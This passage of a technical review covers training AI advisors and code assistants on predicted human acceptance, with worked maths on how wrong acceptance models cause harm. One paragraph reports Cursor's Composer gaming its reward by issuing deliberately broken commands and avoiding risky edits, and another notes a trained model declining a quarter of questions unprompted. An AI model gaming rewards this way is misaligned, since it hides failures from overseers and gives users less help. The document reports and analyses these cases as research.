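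1. The speaker, a small open model called Mistral-7B, writes ten replies to each of about 10,000 questions, with instructions to express its confidence.
2. The researchers extract the short answer from each reply and check whether it is right.
3. The listener, also Mistral-7B, reads each reply and gives a probability of accepting it. A probability above the median, 0.66, counts as acceptance.
4. The researchers pair replies to the same question and mark the better one. The best replies are right and accepted, or wrong and rejected. Next come right answers that the listener rejects, and last come wrong answers that it accepts.
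5. About 14,000 such pairs go into direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

The researchers instructed the listener to ignore its own knowledge, but it did so poorly, so they deleted the answer from each reply before the listener read it. The listener then had mainly the tone and the supporting detail to judge.

Unlike team utility, this ranking puts a hedged wrong answer above a hedged right one, even though a person who rejects either still has to look up the answer. This discourages the speaker from hedging when it is right. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking may not match what users want and that its caution may not suit every application.

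They then tested the result on five online workers, who accepted or rejected replies to 100 questions as if the replies came from a teammate in a trivia game. The table leaves out questions whose answers the workers knew. The last row is calculated by subtraction.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies counted | 79 | 78 |
| Right and accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right but rejected | 6 | 7 |
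| Wrong but accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong or missing, and rejected | 10 | 24 |

The workers accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and almost as many right ones, but more than a third of the answers they accepted from it were still wrong.

The human test didn't compare the LACIE model with one trained only to prefer right answers, so it doesn't show how much the listener contributed. The automated tests, which did include that comparison, measured how well the listener's acceptance separated right answers from wrong ones, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The original Mistral-7B scored 0.54, the model trained only on correctness 0.58, and the LACIE model 0.74.

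The LACIE model also declined to answer a quarter of the questions, up from less than 1%, although its training examples included no such responses. When it was right, it often sounded more authoritative. It explained one answer about the attack on Pearl Harbor with "Duh", and the researchers note that users may find this manner off-putting.

### Rewarding what a reader can predict

A long reply can contain many claims, so a single accept-or-reject label describes a reader's response poorly. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead models what the reader comes to believe. The reader sees a paragraph, later faces a related question, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward for the paragraph is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the right answer.

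Suppose a doctor reads a case report and has to choose between two diagnoses, the first of which is right in 60% of similar cases. If the report leads the doctor to give the first diagnosis a probability of 60%, the average reward is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or −0.67. If an overconfident report raises that probability to 95%, the average reward falls to −1.23. This score is proper, unlike the expected team utility in the 2021 threshold method.

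Training has two stages. In the first, Llama 2 7B, another small open model, writes many paragraphs on the same topic. A larger model merges them into one paragraph and states each claim with a confidence that reflects how often the claim appeared in the originals. Llama then learns to write like these merged paragraphs.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. Asking people for forecasts at every step would be slow and expensive, so the researchers train a surrogate reader to imitate the forecasts of a larger language model. One part of the surrogate lists the possible answers in a paragraph, and another gives each a probability.

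Band and colleagues compared their model with one trained by reinforcement learning for factual accuracy. Human readers on trivia questions and simulated readers on science questions both made much better calibrated forecasts with the new model, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. The new model's calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, although it had far less factual knowledge, so a model can learn to express uncertainty well without being very accurate.

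Neither experiment covers people with opinions of their own. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded questions whose answers people knew, and Band and colleagues asked readers to ignore what they knew. A doctor who has already made a diagnosis may discount the text, so a developer would have to add the doctor's initial judgement h to the model of the reader.

Readers interpret words such as "probably" differently from one another, so an average can mislead here too. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore uses a distribution to model the confidence readers perceive, which captures both the average and how much readers agree.

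### Hiding code that programmers would reject

For code assistants, developers can use records of real acceptances instead of a simulated listener. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, start from the time a suggestion saves. Let p be the chance that the programmer accepts it. If rejecting a suggestion leaves the programmer with the same code to write as before, then

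time saved = p × (writing time − editing time) − checking time − waiting time

The assistant should show the suggestion only if this is positive, which means that p must be above

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

Suppose a programmer takes 40 seconds to write a function, or 10 seconds to edit a suggestion after accepting it. If waiting for the suggestion takes 1 second and checking it takes 5, it is worth showing when the probability of acceptance is above 20%. A short completion that saves 3 seconds of typing but takes 2 seconds to check is worth showing only when that probability is above 67%.

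The researchers could not predict checking time well from the logs, so their method uses only p. They fitted two models to two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft who used GitHub Copilot. The first uses the code and the programmer's recent actions, and can stop the assistant from generating a suggestion. The second uses the finished suggestion and controls whether the programmer sees it.

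In past sessions, the method could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, about 95% of which programmers rejected, or 53%, of which they rejected 91%. The other 9% make up a fifth of all the suggestions that programmers accepted. Hiding the 53% would still raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to about 38%, so the acceptance rate can rise even when programmers lose useful suggestions. (The paper gives 45.6%, which it calls a likely overestimate, but its formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.)

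Acceptance also depends on things the logs don't record. In the researchers' earlier study of 21 programmers, knowing what the programmer was doing at the time raised the accuracy of predictions from 62% to 84%.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested using predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used an acceptance model to select among the fragments. When the program already contained at least one line of the solution, the selected fragment was in the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token (a word or part of a word).

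Every fragment was correct, but a single token saves the programmer almost no time. A first line is more likely to match what the programmer wants than a whole function is, so rewarding acceptance favours suggesting a solution in small pieces. The acceptance model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may explain part of the bias.

### Rewarding accepted code

In September 2025 Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, announced that it had trained its suggestion model, Tab, on users' responses. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward:

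- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing.

If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The 0.25 works like a penalty for each interruption, so Tab does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

This simple reward has the weakness that Mozannar and colleagues found. A single word that users accept 90% of the time gets an average reward of 0.65, while a whole function that they accept half the time gets 0.25, even if the function saves far more work. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

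Cursor's Tab has no separate acceptance model. Its suggestions vary at random, and training makes those that received high rewards more likely. Each training update is valid only if it uses responses to the current version of Tab, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. This also keeps the training up to date with users' habits.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer. That is an improvement if the accepted suggestions were as useful as before, but the report doesn't measure their usefulness.

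GitHub achieved a similar shift in 2025 without using acceptance as the training reward. It trains the model behind Copilot's next edit suggestions with reinforcement learning, using a large reasoning model's grades for correctness and readability as the reward. GitHub uses acceptance to test new versions before release. The November version showed 24.5% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 26.5% higher.

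Cursor later extended its approach to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that 2.28% more of Composer's edits stayed in users' code and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. As with Copilot, whether users keep the code is a better measure than whether they click to accept it.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first left invalid commands out of the training data, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the training. Such loopholes are a risk whenever a model is trained on users' reactions, since it can avoid a bad reaction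 without giving better help.

### Can a language model stand in for the user?

Most developers don't have as many live user responses as Cursor, so many train and test assistants with simulated users. Several studies from 2026 compare simulated users with real people.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) uses an earlier experiment in which people read the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The table shows how often people and three small open models relied on answers about college mathematics.

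| Certainty of the wording | People | Qwen 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 5% | 10% | 95% |
| Moderate | 59% | 9% | 3% | 95% |
| Weak | 15% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The best model tested, Mistral Small, was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. LACIE avoids part of this problem because its threshold is the listener's own median, so the listener only has to rank replies correctly. This does not help a developer who needs to know how often people will accept advice.

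Newer models make different mistakes. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant agreed or disagreed with something the user had said, and had simulated users write the next message. The table shows how often real users and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna objected when they replied. Another language model judged whether the assistant was right.

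| The assistant | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees and is right | 19% | 21% |
| Disagrees and is wrong | 24% | 49% |
| Agrees and is right | 7% | 16% |
| Agrees and is wrong | 12% | 58% |

Real users objected mainly when the assistant disagreed with them, while Luna objected mainly when the assistant was wrong. Luna sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Such a user would seldom accept an advisor's confident mistakes, so training an advisor against it would understate how easily the advisor could mislead real people. Huang told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, but Luna still disputed wrong corrections almost as often.

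Simulated users can also be too easy to persuade. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Simulated replies matched those of customers who went on to buy, but for customers who didn't, 25.1% of the real replies showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer service tasks. It found that the simulators were too cooperative and that more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

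Since the errors go in different directions, a developer can't correct them all with one adjustment. Agreement among several simulators is also weak evidence that they are right. In *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026), six language models predicted how people in 12 countries answered survey questions. Errors common to all six accounted for 58% of the variation in error. Correcting the predictions for five countries with real answers from the other seven reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. A modest sample of real responses might similarly improve a simulated acceptance model, although nobody in this study was responding to advice.

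The choice of simulator also affects the trained assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant against different simulated users and then tested them with 283 people. People preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, no better than chance, when the simulator was a language model role-playing a user, and 58% of the time when the simulator had learned from real users' messages. Larger role-playing models brought no improvement, but a larger simulator trained on real messages did, according to an automated benchmark.

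### How people respond to current models

Those preferences show which assistant people liked, but people can like an advisor without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a language model or another person. They rated the language models more trustworthy and convincing, but their final donations did not differ between the two groups or from those of people who got no advice. One possible reason is that the human and AI advisors recommended nearly the same amounts. Still, a developer who estimated acceptance from such ratings would have overestimated the language models' influence.

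People rely less on generative AI after seeing it fail, but the change can be small. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Those who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21. At the success rates they had seen, the chance would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a drop of 20 cents compared with the 6-cent drop in bids. An acceptance model that assumes people fully adjust to an advisor's record would overestimate how much seeing mistakes changes their behaviour.

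## What happens when the assumed behaviour is wrong

A developer's assumptions about how people respond to advice can be wrong in several ways, and these mistakes differ greatly in how much harm they do. Suppose a developer trains an advisor on the assumption that radiologists accept half of the advice that contradicts them. The level is wrong if they accept only a quarter. The pattern is wrong if they accept half on average, but on different scans from the ones the developer expected. The developer may also misjudge how much radiologists mind the effort of reading a scan. Or the assumption may have been correct for the old advisor, but radiologists respond differently to the new one.

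### The level and the pattern

An error in the level of p alone can be harmless. If effort carries no penalty and p depends only on the case, the benefit of any recommendation is proportional to p. A developer who estimates every p at twice its true value will expect twice the real benefit from every advisor, but will still rank the advisors correctly.

This changes when each contradiction adds a penalty k to the loss. Suppose k is 0.1, and the developer estimates p at 0.6 when it is really 0.3. Under the rule p(2q − 1) > k, the advisor then speaks when it is more than 58% likely to be right, although speaking lowers the expected loss only above 67%. A contradiction that is 60% likely to be right raises the expected loss by 0.04.

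Adding the same amount to every estimate of p also distorts the pattern, because it changes the ratios between the estimates. In the earlier example with two kinds of scan, the less accurate Advisor 2 was the better choice only if p was more than 1.5 times as high on type B as on type A. If the true values are 20% on type A and 40% on type B, the ratio is 2 and Advisor 2 is better. A developer who overestimates both by 30 points estimates 50% and 70%, a ratio of 1.4, and chooses Advisor 1. The mistake lowers team accuracy from 81% to 80.5%.

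Getting the pattern backwards does more damage. A developer who expects acceptance rates of 10% on type A and 70% on type B chooses Advisor 2. If the true rates are reversed, that choice lowers team accuracy by 4.75 points.

### A bound for single decisions

A short argument limits the damage when each decision stands alone. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the developer knows the contradiction cost. Suppose also that the estimated acceptance probability p̂ is within ε of the true p for every case and every possible recommendation, including its stated confidence. When the advice contradicts the person, the developer's calculation of the expected loss is off by

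(p̂ − p) × [V(y, ŷ) − V(y, h)]

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the error is at most ε, and it is zero when the advice agrees with the person. The calculated average loss L̂ of any advisor is therefore within ε of its true average loss L.

Let m̂ be the advisor with the lowest calculated loss, and m* the advisor with the lowest true loss. Then

L(m̂) ≤ L̂(m̂) + ε ≤ L̂(m*) + ε ≤ L(m*) + 2ε

The middle step holds because m̂ has the lowest calculated loss. The chosen advisor's loss is therefore at most 2ε higher than the best advisor's. This bound excludes any further loss from limited training data or poor optimisation.

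When estimated acceptance rates are off by ε, choosing an advisor based on them can lower team accuracy by 2ε. Suppose a person is always wrong, and two advisors always give the right answer but state different levels of confidence. The developer estimates that the person accepts 50% of the advice from either, but the true rates are 60% and 40%. Each estimate is off by 10 points, but choosing the second advisor instead of the first lowers team accuracy by 20 points, from 60% to 40%.

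Usually the loss is much smaller, because a wrong assumption matters only when an advisor contradicts the person. If neither advisor contradicts the person on more than a fifth of cases, an ε of 0.1 can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. On a yes-or-no question where acceptance doesn't depend on stated confidence, the loss is at most ε times the share of cases on which the two advisors disagree. In each of those cases, one advisor must agree with the person, so only the other can contribute an error.

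### Where the bound fails

The condition that p̂ is accurate for every possible recommendation is hard to meet. Suppose only 1% of the old advisor's contradictions concerned patients under 40, and the acceptance model overestimates p by 50 percentage points for those patients but is exact for everyone else. Its average error on the old data is half a point. If half of the new advisor's contradictions concern patients under 40, the average error rises to 25 points.

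Training makes such a shift more likely because it favours advice that the model predicts people will accept, so it tends to select advice whose acceptance the model overestimates. A low average error on past records does not prevent this.

The simulations by Wolczynski and colleagues avoid much of this problem because the simulated experts use the same formula for every advisor, accepting advice based on their own confidence and the advisor's. What the developer learns from their responses to an ordinary model therefore largely applies to TeamRules. Real experts might respond differently to an if-then rule than to a bare prediction, even if both came with the same confidence.

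The bound also weakens when decisions are linked. Suppose a doctor makes H decisions in a row, each with a loss of at most 1, and the estimated adherence level θ is off by at most ε. An error at one step can affect the loss at that step and at every later one. Adding up these effects gives a bound of ε × H × (H + 1), compared with 2ε for a single decision. With an ε of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 for one decision and 1.1 for ten. For a hundred decisions it is 101, which is more than the largest possible total loss, so it gives no guarantee.

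### The wrong cost

An error in the contradiction cost k is fairly mild if the developer has the right acceptance probabilities. The resulting loss is at most the error in k times the difference in contradiction rate between the chosen advisor and the best one. Suppose the developer uses 0.10 when k is really 0.05, and so chooses an advisor that contradicts people in 8% of cases, while the best one would do so in 15%. The loss is at most 0.05 × 0.07, or 0.0035.

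An error in the solving cost λ can matter more, because under the threshold rule λ also determines which advice people accept. Suppose a developer trains an advisor for people who are always right (β = 1) and have a λ of 0.5. Their threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. But the actual users have a λ of only 0.2, so their threshold is 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.90. When the advisor's confidence is between 0.75 and 0.90, the developer expects users to accept its advice, but they solve the case themselves. The assumed p is then 1 and the true p is 0, so the 2ε bound is uninformative.

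The table compares two invented advisors that state their confidence honestly.

| | Trained for a threshold of 0.75 | Trained for a threshold of 0.90 | No advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% on 60 scans in 100, 60% on the rest | 95% on 10 scans in 100, 60% on the rest | – |
| Team utility if λ is 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Team utility if λ is 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The developer expects the advisor in the first column to add 0.06, but in use it adds nothing because its users read every scan themselves. The work of making it 80% reliable on 60 scans is wasted, although the advisor does no harm.

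Overestimating the confidence at which people accept advice can do harm. Suppose the developer trains for a threshold of 0.90, but people accept advice from 0.75 upwards. The training objective is flat wherever it assumes that people will solve the case themselves, so it doesn't correct the advisor's stated confidence between 0.75 and 0.90. If the advisor states 80% confidence on scans where it is right 60% of the time, people accept its advice and earn 0.2 on average, when solving the case themselves would have earned 0.5. Calibrating the advisor over the whole range of confidence, including below 0.90, reduces this risk.

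A hospital can also weigh costs differently from its staff. Radiologists might behave as if λ were 0.2 while the hospital, with a long queue of patients, puts it at 0.5. The developer should then use 0.2 to predict which recommendations the radiologists will accept and 0.5 to score the results.

### When people respond to the new advisor

Even a perfect acceptance model can become outdated as soon as the new advisor is deployed. Suppose radiologists accept an advisor's advice with probability 0.8 − 2c, where c is the share of scans on which it contradicts them.

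| | Old advisor | New advisor, as predicted | New advisor, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the radiologist | 10% of scans | 25% of scans | 25% of scans |
| Right when it does | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Acceptance probability | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Gain in team accuracy | 3.6 points | 6.0 points | 3.0 points |

The developer predicts a large improvement, but the team does worse than before. Estimating p again and retraining may not solve the problem. With a p of 30% and some penalty for effort, training produces an advisor that contradicts people less often. Acceptance then recovers, and the next round of training produces an advisor that contradicts people more often again. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar oscillation in their early trials. Even if the process settles, it may not produce the best advisor, because each round ignores how an extra contradiction affects the acceptance of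 all other advice.

The alternative is to include how people respond to advice in the training objective. Amin and colleagues do this by assuming that unsure people accept advice with probability 1 − D, where D is how often the advisor contradicts them when they are sure. This works only if the assumed response is about right. In the earlier example, radiologists misread 40% of the scans they were unsure about. One advisor misread 25% of those scans, with D = 5%, and the other misread 15%, with D = 50%.

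| Acceptance probability on unsure scans | Team error, D = 5% | Team error, D = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − D | 25.75% | 27.5% |
| 1 − D/2 | 25.4% | 21.25% |
| Always 1 | 25% | 15% |

A developer who assumes 1 − D chooses the advisor that rarely contradicts people. That choice raises the error on these scans by about 4 points if acceptance falls only half as fast as assumed, and by 10 points if D has no effect. The last row is plausible because Lu and Yin found that earlier agreement no longer affected people's reliance once they had learned the advisor's overall accuracy. Users might therefore behave as in the first row initially, and more like the last row as they gain experience.

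### Tests with the wrong acceptance model

Wolczynski and colleagues tested a mismatch directly, using the heart disease data and simulated doctors. They took a trained TeamRules advisor whose acceptance model predicted the first doctor's responses well, with an AUC above 0.9. They then paired the same advisor with other doctors, adding more and more random noise to the doctors' acceptance behaviour. (The main text instead describes adding the noise to the acceptance model.)

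The advisor added less value as the doctor's actual behaviour moved further from the assumed behaviour. Where contradicting the doctor was heavily penalised and there was little to gain from advice, the advisor sometimes left the team worse off than the doctor alone. The researchers therefore added a check in which the doctor first works with the advisor on a separate set of cases, and the advisor goes into use only if it adds value there. This check prevented the losses, but in most settings the advisor passed, so the check made no difference.

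The result is encouraging about random errors in the predicted pattern of acceptance. It gives less information about errors in the overall level of acceptance, because AUC measures only whether the model ranks cases correctly. Halving every predicted acceptance probability, for example, would leave the AUC unchanged. Random noise is also a gentler test than a consistent error, such as failing to predict that a whole department ignores advice about one disease.

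In the admissions simulations by Mahmood and colleagues, a wrong assumption about people's confidence thresholds mattered mainly when the true thresholds were mostly very high or very low. People with very high thresholds accept nearly everything, so every case should count about equally, but the default weight of 1 − confidence still makes the cases they are unsure about count much more.

Systems with two specialist models can make a different mistake, by sending a case to the wrong specialist. Amin and colleagues analyse this for errors that fall evenly across cases. If ρ is the share of cases that go to the wrong specialist, then

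gain over the best single model = gain with perfect routing − ρ × Δ

where Δ is how much the loss would rise if every case went to the wrong specialist. Suppose perfect routing gains 5 points and Δ is 40 points. Misrouting a tenth of the cases leaves a gain of 1 point, and misrouting a fifth makes the system 3 points worse than the single model.

The paper's main text gives a more optimistic result, in which half of the guaranteed gain remains even when the system routes cases at random. That cannot be right, because choosing at random between two models cannot, on average, beat the best single model. The whole gain must therefore be gone when half of the cases go to the wrong specialist, which means that Δ is at least twice the gain from perfect routing. The appendix reaches the optimistic result by assuming that Δ is smaller than that gain, which is impossible if there is any gain. A developer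 can expect to lose at least a fifth of the gain when a tenth of the cases go to the wrong specialist.

In the researchers' simulation with college applicants, the gain shrank steadily as the routing labels became less accurate. But in their image test, routing by the specialists' confidence worked as well as ideal routing, so misrouting need not be a serious problem in practice.

### Planning for the lowest plausible adherence

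Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider sequences of decisions where the developer knows only that the adherence level θ lies between a lower and an upper limit. They prove that planning as if θ were at its lower limit gives the best worst-case result over that range.

The plan designed for the lower limit of θ does at least as well when θ is higher. In every state, it recommends an action at least as good as the person's usual one, given how the person will handle later steps, so following it more often can't hurt. The plan's worst case is therefore at the lower limit, where no other plan can do better, so no other plan can have a better worst case.

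The result makes estimation easier, since the developer needs only a safe lower limit for θ. It also holds if adherence varies between states or over time, as long as it never falls below the limit. The lowest θ is the worst case for the plan designed for it, but the paper goes too far in extending this claim to all plans. In its own five-state example, the original plan earned less when θ was 0.475 than when it was 0.2.

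The guarantee also has a price. Suppose the developer of the five-state treatment plan believes that θ is between 0.85 and 1.

| | θ = 0.85 | θ = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual policy, the best advice for θ = 0.85 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Corrected plan with the new treatment | 0.479 | 0.550 | 0.514 |

The worst-case rule selects the usual policy, which falls 0.05 short of the best plan if doctors follow all advice. The new treatment falls short by at most 0.021, so a developer who wants to limit regret, meaning the shortfall from the best plan for the true θ, would choose it. The new treatment also does better on average if the two values of θ are equally likely. Worst-case planning makes more sense when a bad outcome is unacceptable than when the developer cares about average results.

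If the lower limit is 0, no plan has a better worst case than the usual policy. This can easily happen if a few doctors ignore all advice, because the limit has to hold for each person, not just on average.

The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the usual policy and the effects of every action. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that a developer who is unsure of the usual policy can plan for the worst one in a given set. The calculation stays manageable if the policies in the set can vary independently in each state. They also consider people who adopt only a limited number of the recommended changes, for whom even approximating the worst case is computationally hard.

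For single decisions, assuming the lowest acceptance rate is safe only if people accept right and wrong advice equally often. Suppose people accept 30–50% of right advice and 10–40% of wrong advice, and the advisor is right 55% of the time when it contradicts them. If both acceptance rates are at their lowest, each contradiction raises expected accuracy by 12 points. In the worst case, people accept 30% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, and each contradiction lowers expected accuracy by 1.5 points.

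### Averaging, personalising and checking

A developer can average over plausible kinds of behaviour instead of preparing for the worst case. For single decisions, this is often the same as using the average p for each case, because the team loss is linear in p. Averaging does help with threshold rules, where it keeps the advisor from depending on a single guess about λ. If half of the users have a threshold of 0.75 and half have 0.90, advice with a stated confidence of 0.80 should count half as much in training as advice that everyone accepts.

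When decisions are made in sequence, the average rate at which people follow advice can hide differences between them that affect which recommendations work best. Suppose half of the doctors in the five-state example follow advice half the time, and the other half always follow it. Recommending the new treatment to everyone earns 0.475 on average, less than the 0.50 from the usual policy. Recommending it only to the doctors who always follow advice earns 0.525.

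Personal models can therefore recover value that no single plan can, but they need enough data on each person, and an advisor that suits one person may not suit the next. In the heart disease simulations, the overconfident doctor would probably reject much of the less confident advice from the TeamRules advisor built for the doctor who was suitably unsure about female patients. The unsure doctor would miss useful advice if given the overconfident doctor's advisor.

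A trial before deployment catches some of these mismatches, but a small trial can miss many of them. The validation set for the heart disease data has only 87 cases. In a trial of that size, if the advisor changes a tenth of the doctor's decisions, the measured gain in accuracy has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. The trial could not reliably distinguish an advisor that raises accuracy by 3 points from one that lowers it by 3. With 1,000 cases, the standard error falls to 1 point. Wolczynski and colleagues recommend starting with a limited rollout, which would also provide more data.

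After deployment, the developer has to decide how far back to look when estimating p. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite methods for processes that change suddenly at unknown times and others for processes that drift slowly. For example, p might start near 0.5 and fall by 0.1 over every 100 contradictions.

| Contradictions used for the estimate | Standard error | Error from outdated data |
|---|---|---|
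| 25 | 0.10 | about 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.05 | about 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.02 | about 0.20 |

Using all available records would give the most precise-looking estimate and the least accurate one.

### Who plays the person in the tests

Many of the reported gains come from simulated people who behave much as the training method assumes.

| Study | Who made the final decisions | How their behaviour compared with the training model |
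|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Simulated people | Followed the same threshold rule |
| Amin and colleagues | Simulated people, based partly on real annotators | Followed the same acceptance rule |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | Simulated experts | Followed a rule that the model learned from samples, with added noise in one test |
| Grand-Clément and Pauphilet | Simulated operators and patients | Followed the same adherence model, sometimes with plans made for full adherence |
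| Mahmood and colleagues | Simulated officers, then 130 online workers | Some simulated thresholds differed from the assumed ones, and the workers behaved freely |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Simulated people, then new participants | The participants behaved freely |

Tests on simulated people who behave exactly as the model assumes can show whether the optimisation works, but they tend to overstate the benefit because no developer has exactly the right model in practice. In experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the altered display had only about a third of the predicted effect on how often people changed their responses. Accuracy still improved on nearly all tasks, so a model can be quite wrong about the size of an effect and still lead to a better advisor.

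Simulations could test advisors more rigorously with little extra work. A developer could train an advisor for people who go by its stated confidence, then test it with simulated people who go by their own, and vice versa. For sequences of decisions, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet urge developers to calculate how a plan performs at every adherence level before using it. In their machine repair example with an operator who never makes repairs when not following the plan, the loss from assuming full adherence changed sharply when the adherence level, θ, was between 0 and 0.2. A test at one or two values of θ could easily have missed this.
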